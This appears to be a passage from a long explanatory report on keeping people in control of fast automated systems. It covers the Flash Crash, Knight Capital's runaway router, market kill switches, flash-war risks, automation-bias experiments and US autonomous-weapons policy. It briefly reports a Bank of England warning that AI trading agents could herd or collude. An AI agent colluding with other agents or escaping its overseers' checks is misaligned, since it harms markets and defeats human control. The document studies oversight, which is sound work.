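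CME disputed the emphasis on the fund. In a response reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the sale ran. The second figure reflects the algorithm's target and does not answer the criticism that the algorithm ignored the price. But CME was right that many others were selling. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulation that included spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He had placed thousands of E-Mini orders just before the crash, according to Encyclopedia.pub.

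The pause in the E-Mini did not protect individual shares. At about 2:45 many firms' trading systems paused automatically because prices had moved too far, and staff had to judge whether to restart them. They wondered whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms went back to trading by hand but could cover only part of their usual list, because volume had risen nearly tenfold. A significant number withdrew altogether. Sell orders were then filled at "stub quotes", placeholder prices that dealers post when they do not want to trade, and some shares sold for a penny. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices that differed by at least 60 per cent from those at 2:40. The exchanges cancelled these trades after the market closed.

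Each firm's pause was sensible for that firm and gave people time to think, which supervisors of fast machines usually lack. But when many firms paused while the market stayed open, they left it without buyers. CME's pause avoided this in its own market because it stopped everyone at once. The market-wide circuit breakers did not help because they required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and even a fall of that size would not have triggered a halt after 2:30.

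### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because of an error in its software. The facts come from the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted in a settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

The error began with Power Peg, a function in Knight's order router, SMARS, that had been idle since 2003. The router split parent orders into child orders, and Power Peg included a counter that stopped further child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme and reused the flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order, that had once switched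 Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody noticed the omission, and Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work.

From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The market opened at 9:30, so staff had 89 minutes to correct the mistake before it could cause any unwanted trades.

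When trading began, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

This time, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or give automatic alerts, and its figures were late and inaccurate in heavy trading. The router stayed connected to the market while the technology staff looked for the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers as well.

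Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. If these positions had grown evenly, they would have grown by almost $2.5 million a second and passed the account's limit within the first second. The eventual loss averaged a little over $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

A human would have been too slow to intervene in the last half-second of the Flash Crash, but Knight's staff had 45 minutes, which is ample time to disconnect a machine. They spent most of their response time trying to understand the fault before stopping the system. The SEC criticised Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have let staff stop it without waiting for a diagnosis. The rule would also have delayed customers' orders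 whenever an alarm was false, which is a real cost for a broker but a small one compared with losing $10 million a minute.

### Limits that work without a person

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in November 2010 and already in force. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block orders if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, are outside set limits on price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Knight's compliance department had checked the firm's controls against the rule and found them satisfactory, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because a trading desk kept using test data after an exercise. The firm fixed that fault but did not look for similar ones.

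Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. The law firm WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* draws lessons for other brokers, including the need for controls that halt a system when its own behaviour becomes abnormal.

Regulators have added several other stops, which work at different levels:

| Stop | What triggers it | What happens |
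|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit (US and EU) | An order exceeds the firm's limits on price, size or capital | The firm's software blocks the order |
| Price band for one share (US, since 2013) | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds; for most large companies the band is 5 per cent either side of the average of the last five minutes | Trading in the share pauses for five minutes |
| Market-wide halt (US, present thresholds since 2013) | The S&P 500 falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent below the previous day's close | Trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two levels (except late in the day) and until the next day at the third |
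| Kill function (EU, since 2018) | The firm activates it in an emergency | The firm's unfilled orders are cancelled at any or all exchanges |

Pre-trade limits, price bands and market-wide halts need no human action at the moment of danger. People set the thresholds beforehand, when they have time to argue about them, and the machine applies them faster than a supervisor could. The kill function is closer to an ordinary veto because it usually depends on somebody noticing the problem, so EU rules also require real-time alerts within five seconds of the triggering event. After a preset number of repeated executions, a firm's system must switch itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This puts a person in the loop for the restart, and it suits a fault like Knight's, in which the software kept repeating the same action.

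Automatic stops can also cause problems. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused individual shares and exchange-traded funds nearly 1,300 times. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares, and when some of those shares are not trading, dealers struggle to value the fund. The prices of many funds diverged from the value of their holdings, and Encyclopedia.pub describes the rules adopted after 2010 as inadequate that day. The market-wide halts fared better in March 2020, when they stopped trading four times in ten days. The market reopened each time without a repeat of the penny trades of 2010, though share prices kept falling for some days because the pandemic was getting worse.

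The newest worry is that trading programs may increasingly devise their own strategies. On 26 February 2026, the EU's markets regulator published a supervisory briefing (ESMA, 2026) that covers pre-trade controls, testing and governance, and touches on AI because trading firms are using more of it. The briefing is non-binding guidance for national supervisors, who had been applying the existing rules in different ways. In *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS nevertheless advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

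In mid-2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, doubted that firms could realistically keep a person in the loop for everything an AI agent does, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Firms were using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, but she expected this could change quickly. The Bank was considering circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

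Breeden's main reason was the risk of herding, in which many AI agents react to the same event in the same way. A firm's own limits do little to prevent this. If 100 firms each have a limit of $50 million and their agents all sell at once, they can sell $5 billion without any firm breaking its limit, which is more than the sale that preceded the Flash Crash. The Bank is running simulations with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank to find out which features of an agent's design produce herding. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has warned that AI trading agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

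### Could there be a flash war?

Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that armed forces could accidentally cause a military version of the Flash Crash. In his view, rival forces have reason to automate because the faster side gains an advantage, even if its decisions are sometimes worse. Each side can test its own systems but cannot know how they will interact with the enemy's. If those systems respond to each other faster than people can intervene, a small clash could escalate before a commander understands it. Markets have circuit breakers for such cases, but Scharre says there is no good way to call a timeout in war. He had made the same point in Foreign Policy (2018).

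Scharre expects large-scale machine warfare to be several decades away, but describes today's automated air defences as a narrow field in which people already cannot keep up. He accepts that autonomous weapons may be reasonable for some uses. He is firmest about escalation, where he wants people in control because they can follow an ambiguous instruction, such as to defend themselves without starting a war.

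Defense One (2015) argued that a person in the loop can provide the missing emergency stop, a "human circuit breaker". It compared the Flash Crash with the false missile alarm that Stanislav Petrov rejected in 1983. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because software stopped the fall in the E-Mini, and the people who stepped in at trading firms often withdrew from the market. Petrov had minutes to decide, and knowledge that was not in the satellite data. A human circuit breaker is plausible for decisions that allow minutes, such as whether to strike an enemy's territory, but much less so for an exchange of fire between drone swarms.

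The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law takes another view of the same history and urges armed forces to copy the safeguards that financial regulators adopted after 2010. Some of these safeguards would be quite feasible to copy. A pre-trade limit needs no common exchange, because each firm applies it to its own orders. An army could likewise cap how many shots a system may fire, or how long it may operate, before a person must reauthorize it, and a cap of this kind would have contained an error like Knight's.

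A halt that binds both sides is much harder to copy in war. When CME paused the E-Mini, no trader could profit by continuing to trade there, whereas an army that pauses alone lets its enemy attack without being fired on. Even a cap on its own weapons could be dangerous if the enemy learned of it and sent enough decoys to use it up. Nor can anyone undo an attack the way the exchanges cancelled 20,000 trades. Rivals can still agree on rules of behaviour in advance. The United States and the Soviet Union did so for encounters between their warships in 1972, but those ships had human captains with time to follow the rules. Scharre finds the idea of a speed limit on warfare appealing but says he does not know how to make one work.

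Physical limits also slow war more than they slow trading. A trading program can send millions of orders at almost no cost, while a missile battery has a limited number of missiles and needs time to reload, and ships and aircraft take minutes or hours to reach a new target. Automated warfare therefore most resembles automated trading in cyber operations and short-range defence. In a wider conflict, people would often have some time to intervene between exchanges of fire, provided they still understood what was happening.

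Three American officers, Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), imagined a flash war between the US and China. Neither side in their story has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and human leaders give the final order for a limited nuclear exchange, but nobody is sure afterwards what caused it.

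## What experiments show about people who supervise or approve machines

Knight Capital's staff had 45 minutes to disconnect a faulty system, and the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado had about one minute to question a symbol on a screen. Both groups had time to override the machine and did not use it well. Accidents cannot show how common such failures are, because investigators do not study the shifts on which a supervisor caught the error. Psychologists have therefore tested people in laboratories and simulators since the 1940s. Most of the early experiments studied people on the loop, and many later ones study people in the loop.

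### Watching for something that rarely happens

The Royal Air Force suspected that radar operators became less reliable as a watch went on, and asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his clock test of 1948, service personnel watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps and had to report the occasional double step. According to the National Academies, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour, then declined more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

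After this decline, the watchers still caught about nine in ten of the signals they would have caught at the start. But Mackworth had to include enough double steps to measure the decline, whereas the supervisor of a good machine may wait months for an error. The clock test cannot show how much attention remains after such a long wait.

Bainbridge (1983) went further than Mackworth's numbers in *Ironies of Automation*, writing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour if very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor the system, and she asked who would notice if the alarm stopped working. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

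Bainbridge was a psychologist who studied process plants, where operators control things such as temperature and flow. Her main argument was that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, usually the easy ones, and leave the operator to handle whatever goes wrong. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Yet operators usually have to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than normal running.

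Operators also lose track of the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system has no time to do this. Automatic control can also mask a fault. If a tank leaks slowly and the controller keeps topping it up, the level looks normal until the controller can no longer keep up with the leak.

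Checking the machine's decisions is even harder. A company installs automatic control because it decides faster or better than a person, then asks a person to check that its decisions are correct. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" because the operator can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

Her paper is an argument and reports no experiment of her own. The loss of skill is hard to test in a laboratory because it takes years. If she is right, though, automation reduces control in two ways. A faster machine leaves less time to override it, and after a few years of watching it, the supervisor takes longer to respond. She suspected that the automated plants of her day still worked well partly because their supervisors had once run them by hand, which later generations would not have done.

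### How long drivers take to resume control

Research on automated cars has produced hundreds of measurements of response time. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulator while the car drives itself. An alert sounds or an obstacle appears, and the researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, gathered 520 average take-over times from 129 studies. Drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over in the same experiment, and when the alert was a sound or vibration. They took over later when they were holding a device or looking at something unrelated to driving. Age had no consistent effect.

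An earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found average takeover times between 1.14 and 15 seconds, with a mean of just under 3. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time. When the car gave them 3 seconds before it reached its limit, they took over in 1.14 seconds on average, and when it gave them 7, they took 3.04. In one experiment with a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20. Drivers who only had to brake at a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, which is still longer than the half-second that a C-RAM operator has to override the gun.

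A driver who responds quickly may still respond poorly. Zhang and colleagues describe another review, of eleven studies, that linked longer warnings to better take-overs and concluded that less than 7 seconds was too short for a fully distracted driver.

Average take-over times hide the slowest drivers, who matter most for safety. If nine drivers in ten take over in 2 seconds and the tenth needs 12, the average is 3 seconds, but a car that gives 7 seconds' warning will leave one driver in ten without enough time. Martens and Zhang (2020) acknowledged this limit in their own data in *Transition from automated to manual driving*. They noted that collisions come from the outliers, and that they had analysed how quickly drivers took over, but not how well.

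Nearly all these studies used simulators, in which volunteers probably expect something to happen. Drivers also take over a task that many of them practise everyday, and they often get an alert when they must act. A supervisor of a weapon or a payment system may first have to work out whether anything is wrong. Three seconds is therefore closer to a minimum than to an estimate of the time such a supervisor needs.

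### What happens when a decision aid is wrong

Automation bias leads to two kinds of errors. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice even though other information contradicts it.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, tested both in a simulated flight task. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), they recruited 80 student volunteers and gave half of them a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The other half had only the instruments. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the students without it outperformed those with it. Aviation Today added that the response rate was much lower with the aid than without it.

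*Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares how students handled identical events with and without an aid, and attributes the errors of omission to the presence of the aid rather than to carelessness. Students with the aid did slightly better when it worked properly.

Whether an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails. Suppose it raises correct responses from 90 to 93 per cent when it works but lowers them from 90 to 60 per cent when it fails. People then give more correct responses overall if the aid fails on fewer than one event in eleven. An organisation that counts all errors equally would be right to install such an aid if it fails once in a hundred events. The calculation changes if the errors people miss are also the most harmful.

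Professionals make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put pilots of modern airliners through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this is a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more accountable. When pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to remember cues that they had expected but that had not been there. Similarly, the crew of the *Vincennes* had reported that an aircraft was descending when it was not.

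A more accurate machine can make its supervisors less watchful. In a 2016 review, Lyell and Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. The total number of errors may still fall. If a machine is wrong in 5 per cent of cases and its supervisor catches four errors in five, errors remain in 1 per cent of cases. If an upgrade reduces the machine's errors to 1 per cent but the supervisor now catches only one in five, errors remain in 0.8 per cent. The supervisor then catches errors in only 0.2 per cent of cases, down from 4 per cent before the upgrade.

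### Advice from an AI about friend or enemy

The flight experiments used small groups and conventional software. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the recommendation was right.

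People who knew the least about AI changed their answers after its advice in 20 per cent of cases. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with moderate knowledge and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to overconfidence among people who have learned a little about a subject.

But switching is not necessarily a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. In the practice rounds, which had no time limit, participants correctly identified an average of 2.65 out of five aircraft, when guessing would have given 2.5. People who can barely do the task have little reason to prefer their own answer. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about who relies too much on an AI than about who follows its advice.

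Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a task that they could do. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes would mean the deaths of children, and the robot told them that it could be wrong.

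When the robot disagreed, the 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their identification in 58 per cent of cases, and the 423 participants in the second, online experiment did so in 67 per cent. Accuracy after a disagreement fell from 72 to 54 per cent in the first experiment and from 65 to 41 per cent, worse than chance, in the second. The robot's appearance mattered little, since a machine that gave its answer in a text box changed almost as many minds as a talking humanoid.

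Switching to the robot's answer can be reasonable even in this task. Suppose a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and believes the robot is right 85 per cent of the time. If the two disagree and their errors are independent, the odds that the robot is right are 0.28 × 0.85 to 0.72 × 0.15, or about 2.2 to 1, so the participant should switch. The mistake was to believe the robot was skilled without evidence. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9.

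The setting encouraged this mistake because participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its answers were random. They were university participants and people online, not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task did not resemble real targeting. The effect of missing feedback carries over best, since someone who approves strikes or rejects insurance claims may also seldom learn which decisions were wrong.

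### Are people with AI better than either alone?

An experiment with deliberately bad advice cannot show whether people and useful AI work well together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95 per cent of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so that person was in the loop.

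The researchers expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). This deficit was slightly larger for decisions between fixed options. For creative tasks such as writing or making images, the combination had a small advantage that could have been due to chance.

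Most of the pattern depends on who is better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both effects with the same experimental design:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
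| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI in the wrong cases. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep a person in the loop permanently. An expert's approval improves the result while the AI is weaker than the expert. If the AI overtakes the expert, the same approval starts to lower average accuracy, and a manager who looks only at that average has a reason to remove the approval step.

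Average accuracy doesn't reflect how serious each error is. A reviewer who wrongly overrules ten minor decisions but stops one catastrophic one lowers accuracy and may still be worth having. Vaccaro and colleagues count only the kinds of performance that the experimenters measured, and they acknowledge that legal, ethical or safety reasons can rule out full automation. Their results varied greatly between experiments, all of which came out before mid-2023, when language models were much weaker. AI has probably overtaken people on more tasks since then, which would make the unfavourable case more common.

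The researchers propose dividing a task in advance, so that the AI does only the parts at which it is clearly better than people. Only three of the experiments had tried this. In those, people and AI together did better on average than either alone, but there were too few results to rule out chance.

### Future officers

Most of these participants had no military training. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft test in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also about 25 or younger and had attended university.

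On the easier aircraft, where participants could check the visible features against a guide, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent, including trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, according to a statistical model. The aid's testing also mattered more to cadets, who switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested aid as for one still in testing, while civilians hardly distinguished between the two.

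Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and take this as a sign that people distrust algorithms. The figure probably overstates that distrust, because it seems to cover almost every trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer and there was nothing to reject. Each cadet saw five easier aircraft and received AI advice on about four in nine of them, which makes roughly 524 such trials for the whole group, and the percentages are based on 516.

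The cadets' result shows that people's willingness to follow an AI has limits. Holbrook's participants had to rely on a fading memory and gave way in most disagreements, while the cadets still had features to compare and gave way much less. The experiments differ in other ways too, but a person's approval is likely to be worth more if they can check the answer against something other than the machine.

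It is less clear that military education caused the difference. Cadets were already better at the task in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent for the civilians. The statistical model adjusts for this, but it cannot adjust for every difference between people who choose West Point and people who do not. The civilians had also answered in 2022, before ChatGPT made AI's errors familiar to many people. The researchers wrote the advice themselves, so the experiment did not test a working AI system. A current language model can give plausible reasons for a wrong answer, but this aid could not.

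Participants in *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of ethical decisions in military scenarios, sounded even more sceptical. Those advised by a robot often doubted that it understood morality, and none described following it blindly. People may resist a machine more on moral questions than on identifying an aircraft. But these were participants' own accounts of their decisions, and Mosier's pilots had misremembered theirs.

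### Remedies and their measured effects

In an experiment with one- and two-person crews, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick taught some participants about automation bias. The training reduced errors of commission but not of omission, perhaps because a trained person can question advice on the screen but gets no prompt to look for a problem that the machine has missed. Adding a second person made no difference to either kind of error. Organisations that require two approvals for a serious decision should therefore not assume that the second person will catch what the first missed, particularly if both look at the same screen.

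Practice also helped drivers in Zhang's analysis, who responded faster after an earlier take-over. Bainbridge recommended that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She wanted them to learn general strategies for unfamiliar faults, because operators cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen. By her reasoning, the most reliable systems may require the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice on the job, but that spending is hard to justify after several years without a failure.

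Mackworth found in his later experiments that watchers do better with shorter shifts, breaks and feedback on their performance. Amphetamines also helped for a while. The first three measures cost less than most redesigns, although feedback requires somebody to know the right answer.

Forced delays make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. Holbrook's group suggests requiring a period of deliberation before the AI gives its view, or showing its view only on request. Asking for the person's answer first is not enough, because Holbrook's participants had already given theirs and most still gave way to the AI. A delay also leaves less time to override the AI. It could suit a loan application or a planned strike, but an Iron Dome operator has no seconds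 to spare.

Designers often try to help people by showing the AI's reasons or its confidence in each answer. Across Vaccaro's experiments, neither had a significant effect on how well people and AI performed together. A particular display may still work, since an average of zero can result from a mix of good and bad designs. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the best designs made people verify the output for themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. Information about how well a system performed in testing may be more useful than an explanation of each answer, since the cadets adjusted to that information.

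Giving each person fewer systems to supervise leaves more time for each decision, but the experimental support for doing so is indirect. The aircraft and robot experiments presented one decision at a time, so they cannot show how quickly judgement deteriorates as more decisions arrive. Drivers in Zhang's study responded later when they were looking at something else, and a second drone on another screen could distract a supervisor in the same way. But extra time helps only if people use it to check the machine. Students in the 1999 flight experiment had instruments that could have exposed the computer's errors, yet they did worse than students who flew without the computer.

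Organisations can also plant test errors among the real cases. Airport security services, for example, insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the computer. Her objection is weaker if people know that some cases are tests and learn straight afterwards which ones they were.

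Planted errors can measure a supervisor's attention even if they don't improve it. Suppose a company adds 50 forged invoices to a clerk's list over several months and she stops 30. Her detection rate is about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and the company can see whether it falls after the next upgrade. The forgeries have to resemble real ones, or the test will measure the wrong skill. The company must also ensure that no planted invoice can be paid, and an army that planted false targets would have to ensure that no weapon could fire at them.

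## How governments defined human control of weapons, 2012 to 2025

Governments have to decide how much human supervision a weapon needs. In November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, usually known as Directive 3000.09, which War on the Rocks calls the world's first policy on autonomous weapons. The department revised it in January 2023. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch define autonomous weapons in much the same way, although the definition also covers ordinary systems that armed forces have used for decades.

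### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning an operator can stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage. The directive does not specify how much time the operator must have to intervene. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

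| Class | What the operator does | Is a senior review necessary (2023 text)? |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or target group | No, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an attack | Not for certain defences against objects such as missiles; otherwise yes |
| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment |

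A semi-autonomous weapon may by itself find and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, choose when to fire and home in on the target. The class includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. Crews have to fire these so that the missile's seeker will probably detect only the targets the crew chose.

One decision by an operator can also authorise many attacks, such as 12 strikes on a formation of 12 tanks. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) therefore defines a specific target group as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general type, such as one model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) considers this the most significant clarification in the revision.

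### The senior review and its exceptions

A weapon that needs the senior review must be approved before formal development and again before it is fielded. Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, decide each time. They check, for example, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intends, and will stop or request further instructions if it cannot. They also check the plans for testing and the legal review.

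The defensive exemptions cover systems like the Phalanx. An operator-supervised weapon needs no senior review if it selects only "materiel" targets (equipment) and protects a staffed base or a crewed ship or vehicle from very fast or very numerous attacks. Crewed aircraft, like the two jets that Patriots shot down in 2003, count as equipment, so a Patriot battery defending a base would qualify.

The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. The 2012 text required people to be present at the site or on board, so that someone could shut down a faulty weapon by hand. The new text also exempts networked weapons that defend a base from another location, and supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and ships. Scharre notes that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles applies even when the attack is neither fast nor large.

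Other changes made the policy stricter. Weapons must now have limits on area as well as time. A weapon with any autonomous mode needs a review even if crews normally use another mode, unless one of the exemptions applies. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This rule directly restrains the gradual widening of a weapon's authority through upgrades. The list does not include the number of weapons each operator supervises, so doubling that number would not by itself trigger a new review.

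The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if the military need is urgent. The 2012 text required the three reviewing officials to request a waiver together, while the 2023 text appears to let any one of them request it. The 2012 text also did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 waiver paragraph has no such exception, although other Pentagon rules still require lawyers to examine new weapons.

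Outsiders have had little way to judge how well the review works. According to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), congressional researchers reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through it, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Either the forces had built nothing that needed a review, or they had kept the reviews secret. Congress has since required annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

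### Why the directive never required a person in the loop

The directive's central rule is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require them to exercise that judgement immediately before each attack, so a commander can choose the area, the hours and the kinds of target, and then activate a weapon that finds its targets by itself. The US government explained in a 2018 paper that the appropriate level can differ between weapons, between situations and even between the functions of one weapon.

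Officials have often described the policy differently. According to an article in the magazine Providence, Pentagon officials assured audiences at many conferences that policy would always keep a human in the loop, but this has never been the policy. Some of these assurances may have been true of a particular operation. DiNapoli recounts that in 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters that his forces lacked the authority to have "a human out of the loop". But he was describing the rules of engagement, which commanders can change much more easily than a weapon's design. By February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief AI officer, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

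War on the Rocks reports that many people inside the Pentagon thought its directive on autonomous weapons prohibited them, while campaigners seemed to think the department was stockpiling them. Lawfare explains that the directive bans no type of weapon and only determines which ones need extra scrutiny. Campaigners object to the lack of a ban. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, warns that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop.

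### One sentry gun, several classes

South Korea's SGR-A1, a border sentry robot that Human Rights Watch calls the SGR-1, can fall into different categories under the US definitions depending on settings that outsiders cannot see. It is semi-autonomous if a soldier at the command centre orders each shot, and an operator-supervised autonomous weapon if it fires by itself while the soldier watches and can stop it. If it loses its connection to the command centre and keeps firing, nobody is supervising it.

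The US directive does not bind South Korea. If it did, an SGR-A1 that could fire only on a soldier's order would need no senior review. One with an automatic mode would need review even if soldiers never used that mode, because the gun targets people and the defensive exemptions cover only weapons that target equipment. The manufacturer, Samsung Techwin, denied in 2010 that the gun could fire automatically, which contradicts the engineering journal that reported such a mode. The British defence ministry once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding "higher level intent and direction". No sentry gun can do that, so the SGR-A1 would not count as autonomous under that definition even if it could fire automatically.

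### Meaningful human control

The British campaign group Article 36 proposed the standard of meaningful human control in 2013 to exclude cases in which a person is present but has no real influence. Its example, which DiNapoli cites, is an operator in the loop who presses a fire button each time a light comes on. With no other information, the operator cannot tell a good target from a bad one.

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has asked for a treaty banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand and predict. The committee would permit other autonomous weapons only with limits on targets, duration, area and scale, and with a person able to intervene and switch them off in time.

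Supporters give three main reasons. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to weigh harm to civilians against military advantage, but image-recognition software has made mistakes no soldier would make, such as classifying a school bus as an ostrich. If a weapon commits what would otherwise be a war crime, there may be nobody who intended it and could be punished in court. The third reason is human dignity. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that when a machine picks out a person to kill, nobody has decided whether that person should live.

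The usual objection is that "meaningful" is too vague to enforce. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) calls the word the debate's Achilles' heel and proposes "mindful" control, based on deliberate, conscious judgement. That would probably be no easier to verify. A ban on targeting people is much clearer, but the argument from dignity also applies to weapons the ban would allow. An autonomous missile that attacks tanks also kills the people inside them, and nobody has decided about those people individually either.

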